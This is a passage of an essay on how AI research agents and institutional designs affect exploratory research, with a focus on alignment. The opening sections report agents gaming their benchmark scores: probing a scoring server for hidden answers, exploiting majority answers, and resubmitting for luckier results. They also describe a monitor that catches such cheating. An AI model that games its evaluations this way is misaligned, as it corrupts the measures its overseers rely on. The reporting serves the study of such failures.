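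The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, one found that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the teacher. On a set of coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

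Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks. They also tried the two best chat methods on other subjects. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human score on coding. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then took an idea that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved results by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect their simple way of drawing out the model's preferences was at fault. The agents had also fitted their ideas to two small models and one kind of data, so the ideas may not work elsewhere.

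### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents a wider range of problems in August 2026. They chose ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in a goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes. On every benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

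closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, a better result than the first experiment's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.

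Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of so many scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high on average. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks and refine the promising methods that agents find.

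The agents' work was mostly exploitation, since they improved techniques that already worked. Exploring so little does not seem to have held back their scores. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used another standard approach. Across the ten failures, agents that searched more broadly did not score higher, and starting agents from a human researcher's idea did not help either. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the initial literature review cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

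Variety may have helped more in the April experiment because the published methods were so poor. The bandit models predict the same difference, because a good known method makes exploration less attractive. But existing benchmarks cannot measure what the agents missed by staying close to the literature. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated sufficiently novel, and these methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

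A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, a lower rate than the first experiment might suggest. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most cases, because these agents tended to reveal such plans in their reasoning, but warned that future models might not.

A final trial came closer to the situation that worries alignment researchers, in which a weaker system has to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 training examples, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. The comparison favours Sonnet because it was trying to improve results on the same simulated conversations used to measure both figures,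 and because the full training also had to deal with problems outside the ten failures.

### How faster tests change the horizon

In the worked example, a researcher working alone should test a new line of research only if the time left is more than 3.5 times the length of the test. If AI agents cut a two-year test to two months, the time that must be left falls from seven years to seven months. A researcher with three years left would have to reject the two-year test but could start the two-month version at any time in the next 29 months. For a group of ten who could all use the result, the time that must be left falls from 2.5 years to 2.5 months.

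Few tests would shrink so evenly. Suppose the two-year test consists of a year of coding and analysis, which agents can finish in a month, and a year of laboratory work, which takes as long as before. The test then takes 13 months and needs a horizon of about 3.8 years. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the horizon would only fall to 3.5 years.

AI may also improve the method the researcher already uses. Suppose it doubles that method's yield from 1 unit a year to 2, while the new line would still yield 3 if it worked. The researcher would then need 22 years, instead of seven, to break even on a two-year test of the new line. If AI also halved the length of the test, the researcher would still need 11 years. AI can therefore speed up exploration and still make it less attractive, which might explain why some scientists in the survey said AI encouraged safer projects.

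The calculation changes if agents do the familiar work so well that the researcher's own efforts would add only 0.1 units a year. The researcher would then give up very little by exploring, and a two-year test would be worthwhile with about 2.3 years left. Wen and colleagues hope for something like this. They argue that human researchers are scarce, and that time spent on well-specified problems is unavailable for the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgement. This would require employers to let people spend the freed time on ideas that may fail, instead of asking them to supervise more agents.

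### Work without a reliable score

These figures assume that a test gives the right answer. Suppose instead that it always recognises a line that works but also passes a fraction, f, of those that do not, and that a researcher who adopts a worthless line never finds out. If T is the time left and s is the length of the test, testing is then worthwhile when

T > s(1.4 − 0.8f) / (0.4 − 0.8f)

| Share of worthless lines that pass | Horizon needed for a two-year test | Horizon needed for a two-month test |
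|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 8.25 years | 8.25 months |
| 25% | 12 years | 12 months |
| 40% | 27 years | 27 months |
| 50% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

If the test passes a quarter of worthless lines of research, half of the lines that pass are worthless. If it passes half of the worthless lines, a line that passes is no better a bet than the known method, so the test is not worth running, however fast it is.

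Even when AI agents test many ideas, somebody still has to tell the good ones from the worthless ones that pass. Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas agents can try might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. If each idea has a 1% chance of being good, 150 attempts have a 78% chance of including at least one good idea. But if 5% of the worthless ideas also pass the test, about seven will pass alongside one or two good ones.

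Conceptual alignment research suffers most from this, because experts may disagree about whether a new theory is right, or even about what would count as progress. They can still check a theory by arguing over it and trying to apply it, but this is slower. If agents develop an idea in two months and experts need a year to assess it, the full test takes 14 months and needs a horizon of about four years. That is better than seven years, but most of the 14 months is human work that extra agents cannot shorten. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

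Practical alignment work can also be slow to score. An agent that trains a model for 30 minutes at a time can fit at most 96 runs into 48 hours. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and a two-day test could be run only once in that time. Rare or new failures may have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than AI's general abilities, where feedback is easier to get. In that case, automated research would help most with failures that people already know how to measure.

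### Whether agents could learn to judge

Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because solving it might remove this limit. Experts can give opinions on a research plan even when nobody can score it objectively, but their opinions contain mistakes, as the weak model's labels do. A good weak-to-strong method might train an agent on those opinions without teaching it the mistakes, making it a better judge than the experts. Anthropic gives scoping research projects as an example of a skill that researchers could train this way.

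It would be hard to tell whether the training had worked. In the April experiment, the researchers calculated the score using the correct answer to every test question, but nobody has such answers for research plans. Researchers would have to trust that a method that works on scored tasks also works on unscored ones, but the best method's score fell from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on coding. An agent that had learned to tell experts what they like to hear could also appear to have good judgement.

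Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast whether an experiment will succeed, which would let agents reserve slow tests for the most promising ideas. Codreanu told Gamble that he was optimistic about AI helping scientists rank hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value. Researchers could soon find out whether an agent was good at this by comparing its forecasts of next month's experiments with the results. It would be much harder to test an agent's judgement of theories whose value takes decades to become clear. Researchers could ask agents to pick the most important ideas from those available in 1990, but modern training text includes how those ideas turned out.

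## Institutional designs that protect exploratory research

AI agents can shorten many experiments, but some theories will still take years to judge, and the people working on them need funding in the meantime. Funders and employers have tried several ways of protecting such work. Most of these designs come from calm periods, so even those that work well then may fail once a deadline becomes urgent.

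### Long, stable funding

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system as a regulated monopoly. Telephone revenue paid for the research, so the scientists did not have to apply for grants. Mervin Kelly, who became director of research in 1936, wanted an electronic replacement for the mechanical switches and fragile vacuum tubes in the network. That year he hired the physicist William Shockley. By early 1940, Shockley and his colleague Walter Brattain had tried and failed to build an amplifier from a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity less well than a metal.

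During the Second World War, Bell Labs turned mainly to military work such as radar. Shockley and Brattain dropped the amplifier and worked on problems that included submarine warfare. Secure funding did not keep the exploratory project going under deadline pressure, but it made the project easy to restart. In 1945, Kelly set up a group to study solid materials, and Brattain and John Bardeen demonstrated the first transistor there in December 1947. The interruption also helped somewhat, because wartime researchers who needed better radar detectors had learned to purify germanium, the semiconductor in that transistor.

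In the worked example, waiting can rule out the two-year test, but someone with 30 years left can wait five years and still have plenty of time. Bell Labs could put off its exploration because AT&T expected to need better switches for decades to come.

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge shows how long a funder may have to wait for results. Max Perutz began using X-rays to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937, but the war interrupted his work. In 1947 the UK's Medical Research Council set up a small unit for Perutz and John Kendrew, although neither could yet determine a protein's structure. Perutz found a way to interpret the X-ray patterns in 1953 and had a rough structure of haemoglobin by 1959, 22 years after he started. The unit became the core of the new laboratory in 1962, the year he and Kendrew shared a Nobel Prize.

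A three-year review in 1950 would have found little reason to continue. But the same would have been true of many projects that never worked, and their histories are rarely written. Neither laboratory had a comparison group, so the best evidence on secure support is still the study of Howard Hughes investigators, which also has selection problems. Bell Labs is also hard to copy because AT&T's customers had no alternative provider. After the company broke up in 1984, its research came under more commercial pressure and eventually shrank.

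### Separate units for exploration

An organisation can instead let most of its staff work to deadlines and set up a separate unit for exploration. Management researchers call an organisation ambidextrous if it explores and exploits at the same time. Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman recommend a version in which the exploratory unit has its own staff and working methods, but its head reports to the same senior managers as everyone else.

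In 2004, O'Reilly and Tushman compared 35 attempts by companies to produce breakthrough innovations. More than 90% of the attempts run in separate units succeeded, compared with a quarter of those run through existing departments. However, the companies chose the structures themselves and may have given separate units to the projects they believed in most. The innovations were also mostly products and services, which companies can judge much sooner than scientists can judge a theory.

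Xerox opened a research centre in Palo Alto in 1970, across the country from its headquarters. Within a few years, researchers there built a laser printer, the Ethernet networking system and a personal computer with a graphical display. Xerox made a lot of money from laser printers but left most of the personal computer market to other companies. Distance protected the researchers from the demands of the copier business but made it harder to interest the rest of the company in what they had built. The small implosion group at Los Alamos avoided this problem because it worked in the same laboratory as the people who later had to join it.

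Managers may also not know which parts of a project need exploration. Tillement, Garcias and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Exploitation and Exploration in Hybrid Projects*, followed the design of a nuclear reactor they call NewSFR. The design phase began in 2010 with a budget of €650 million, and more than 600 people worked on it. The design team could draw on three earlier sodium-cooled reactors but also had to meet new goals for safety, waste and cost.

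In the project that Tillement and colleagues studied, members struggled to agree on whether they were exploring or applying what they already knew. Some exploration was deliberate, but the need for more emerged during the work. A separate unit could not have taken charge of these later problems at the start, because nobody had noticed them yet. The study covered one project and aimed to develop a theory, so it doesn't show how common this is. But alignment researchers may face something similar, since a model's unexpected behaviour can turn routine testing into exploration.

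### Choosing by lottery

Both of these designs depend on someone choosing the right people or projects. Lotteries reduce the influence of that judgement. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which pay up to NZ$150,000 over two years for unconventional health research. A panel decides whether each proposal is viable and could transform its subject. The council then draws the winners at random from the proposals that pass.

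Whether a lottery chooses better or worse than reviewers depends on how well they could have ranked the proposals that pass the first check. Suppose 100 proposals pass, the funder can afford 60, and ten of the 100 would lead to something important. A lottery funds six of the ten on average. Reviewers who are good at recognizing such projects might fund eight, but reviewers who distrust unfamiliar ideas might fund only four.

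A lottery also lets the funder measure the effect of its grants. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so later differences in their work are easier to attribute to the grant than in the studies of Howard Hughes investigators or Pioneer Award winners. The funder would need to draw enough winners, though, and follow the losers for as long as the winners.

The check before the draw can still remove the most adventurous ideas. A panel like the one that doubted Capecchi's gene targeting would probably have judged it unviable and kept it out of the draw. Winners also get no more time than they would from an ordinary two-year grant. And a lottery would be a poor way to distribute money in an emergency like the pandemic, because it might select five versions of the same small trial.

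### Removing application deadlines

The US National Science Foundation announced in *Removal of deadlines for program solicitations within the Surface Earth Processes Section* that, from April 2015, researchers could apply for funding from certain earth-science programmes at any time. Four of these programmes had previously had two deadlines a year.

Proposals fell from 804 in 2014 to 327 in the first 11 months without deadlines, a 56% drop in the monthly average, according to *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016). Part of the drop may have been temporary, because anyone with a nearly finished proposal had good reason to submit it for the last deadline, in January 2015.

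Fesler and Fox (2022), in *No-deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis*, made a more careful comparison for the NSF. A simple count of applications before and after a programme drops its deadlines can mislead. In 2019, a five-week government shutdown stopped the agency's review panels and may have reduced applications everywhere. Fesler and Fox therefore compared two polar research programmes that had dropped their deadlines with a weighted average of other geoscience programmes that had kept theirs. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed each polar programme in the years before the change.

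| Outcome | Difference after removing deadlines |
|---|---|
| Proposals received | 123 to 128 fewer |
| Average amount requested | $265,000 to $294,000 more |
| Reviewers per proposal | 0.9 to 1.8 fewer |
| Share of "fair" ratings | 4 to 9 percentage points lower |
| Share of "exceptional" ratings | No consistent change |

Some hurried or weak proposals seem to have disappeared, and the remaining applicants asked for more money. But Fesler and Fox did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. They studied only two of the 12 eligible programmes, which they chose because the comparison fitted well before the change. They warn against applying the results to other programmes.

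The NSF's biology directorate stopped using deadlines in 2018. *NSF BIO Shares Updates on ‘No Deadline’ Policy Metrics* (Charalambakis, 2024) reports that the number of proposals fell while the success rate stayed at about 20%. The directorate must therefore have made fewer awards. The applicant pool did not become less diverse by race, gender or career stage.

A notice about the change, which the University of Houston described to its researchers, argued that people would think more creatively and collaboratively without the stress of a deadline. These figures are not evidence that they did. Reviewers' ratings are a poor measure of exploration because a panel may give its best scores to a safe project. The change also affects only when researchers apply for money. A biologist who wins a three-year grant in March instead of July still has three years, and an untenured one still faces the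 same tenure decision.

In *How can the National Science Foundation cope with an exploding number of grant proposals?*, Blattman suggests that the fall in applications might be short-lived. He adds that a hard deadline is sometimes the only way to get a bureaucracy to act, and predicts that the new system will reward people with better administrators. If he is right, a bold scientist at a badly run university could lose out to a cautious one at a university with an efficient grants office.

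The NSF has extended the policy anyway. In August 2026 it announced 12 funding opportunities worth more than $1.5 billion, many of which accept proposals at any time, according to Granted (2026), a company that helps people apply for grants. In chemistry, the agency replaced the deadline with a limit of two proposals a year for each researcher, and a senior role on a colleague's proposal counts toward that limit (Granted, *NSF Deleted the Chemistry Deadline and Replaced It With a Quota*, 2026). This limit may produce more careful applications, but it also gives chemists a reason not to submit ideas that are unlikely to be funded.

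### How alignment funders and laboratories choose

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities, gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Under the Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had six weeks to submit a short outline, including up to 500 words on the problem and up to 500 on what they would deliver and when. Assessors judged whether each outline was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to succeed. Applicants who passed then spent four weeks improving their proposals with an expert from the Institute's network.

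The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 people or teams applied, 101 reached the second stage and 60 won grants. The grants totalled about £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The Institute used expert reviewers and a moderation board to choose the winners, rather than a lottery that would have given each finalist a 59% chance.

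Several of the winning projects look like exploration. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the mathematics of incentives to the control of AI systems. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which might make models easier to steer towards safer behaviour. The assessors asked for more than incremental improvements and welcomed people new to the field.

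The payment rules are less suited to uncertain work. Grants have no standard length, and the Institute normally pays monthly in arrears after a report on milestones. In Manso's model, someone who needs early results to keep receiving money will prefer the conventional method. The effect of the payment rules therefore depends heavily on what counts as a milestone. If the milestone is finishing a decisive experiment, the team gets paid even when the result is negative, but not if the milestone requires an improvement.

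Grantees also can't count on a second award. The UK AI Security Institute originally said that another round would open in the summer of 2026. It now says on its website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Howard Hughes investigators could plan around a good chance of renewal, but alignment researchers with these grants have to start looking for their next funder well before their projects end.

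Companies can protect exploration by how they assign staff. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has set short, renewable time limits on open-ended projects since 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from developing more capable models to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following.

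Moving people into safety work does not necessarily produce more exploration. When Anthropic did this, its stated aims were to improve its next model's alignment and protect it from theft. The company delayed that model by at least six weeks to make some of this work possible, and its staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Fixing known kinds of security flaw is exploitation, though it was probably a sensible use of their time.

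### Moving the deadline itself

If enough companies joined in, such a delay would give every alignment researcher more time, which none of the other designs can do. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats the ability to hold back AI development as a separate source of safety from progress in research. The two also affect each other, because holding back AI development lengthens the horizon for research.

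On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one, and argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

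Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down, but each fears losing to the others if it slows down first. Kitcher's prize-seekers had similar difficulty leaving the favoured method.

The open letter's signatories differed on what they meant by "pace". Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI said he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Such a slowdown would prevent some acceleration but give researchers no more time than they have at today's pace. Nate Soares thought the letter played down the danger. In comments included in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he objected to phrases such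 as "to realize AI's potential" and doubted that better security or oversight would help once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal for a US law covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government power over the pace of development. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

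Anthropic will start with a voluntary 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) suggests that the wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends because of pressure from investors and competitors.

### What the extra time is worth

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, waiting 14 days at each one would add only 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate, and objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same.

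If the worked example is a guide, each week these delays add to the horizon would lengthen the longest worthwhile test by two days for a researcher working alone, and by five or six days for one of ten researchers who could all use the result.

| Wait for each model | Total for six generations | Added to the longest test worth running alone | Added for one of ten who could all use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
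| 14 days | 84 days | 24 days | 67 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 103 days | 288 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 154 days | 432 days |

These figures are generous because they are calculated as if progress stopped during each wait. But people could keep improving AI with older models, and companies could save up ideas to try as soon as the wait ended.

The waits might still help in another way. Anthropic has ruled out using a new model for research on making later models more capable, but not for research on making them safer. Alignment researchers would therefore have the best model for 14 days before it could speed up the capabilities research they are trying to keep ahead of. That is long enough for several rounds of automated experiments like those Anthropic ran in 2026, which took two to five days each, but far too short for experts to assess a new theory.

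It also matters when people learn about the extra time. Suppose a lone researcher has five years left and wants to run a two-year test. Three more years, announced at the start, would make the test worthwhile. If the same three years came as 36 surprise extensions of a month each, the researcher would never see more than about five years ahead and would never begin. A series of short delays would mostly benefit people whose projects were already short.

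### Objections to slowing down

Some critics think Amodei's plan is far too modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate the agreement. A slowdown of many years would leave enough time for the slow theoretical work that a 90-day wait barely affects.

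Others distrust the people making the proposal. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford to comply and start-ups can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already responded to Amodei's first essay, in September, by asking whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Both objections concern who would write the rules. An independent agency could answer much of both by setting a waiting period that applied only to the most capable models.

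Researchers also disagree about when to use limited time. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the view that safety-minded companies must stop unilaterally. If a global pause proves impossible, he argues, they should stay ahead and use their lead for alignment research at the last possible moment, with help from very advanced AI. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause now, move its researchers to alignment and product work in the meantime, and resume training if others don't follow.

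Alexander's plan suits research that AI can do quickly and people can check. A six-month lead could allow time for an enormous number of scored experiments, but it would not help a human theorist who needed five years, unless they had started long before. Companies that intend to pause late therefore have more reason to fund slow exploratory work now.

No government has yet tested any of this. According to VandeHei and Allen, governments had passed no new laws by early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown.

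### The designs compared

| Design | How it could protect exploration | Best evidence | Record under a real deadline | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, stable funding | Slow work can continue, or restart after an interruption | Histories of Bell Labs and the Cambridge laboratory; the Howard Hughes study | Bell Labs dropped its semiconductor amplifier in the war and resumed the work afterwards | Needs a rich and patient funder; people remember the successes |
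| Separate exploratory unit | Urgent work does not take its staff | O'Reilly and Tushman's comparison of 35 attempts | The implosion group gave Los Alamos an alternative when the plutonium gun failed | Results are hard to hand over, and new unknowns appear elsewhere |
| Lottery | Reviewers have less power to reject unusual ideas | New Zealand's Explorer Grants, with little evidence on results | Calm conditions only | The first check may remove the boldest ideas |
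| No application deadline | People apply when their ideas are ready | Fesler and Fox's comparison of two programmes | Calm conditions only | Researchers get no more time to do the work |
| Alignment Project grants | Assessors look for novelty, and experts help newcomers | Numbers of applications and awards | In use while many expect powerful AI soon; too early to judge | Milestone payments favour predictable work, and renewal is uncertain |
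| Moving the deadline | Everyone has longer to finish and use research | Anthropic's six-week delay | Only voluntary delays so far | Rivals may not wait, and urgent tasks may absorb the time |
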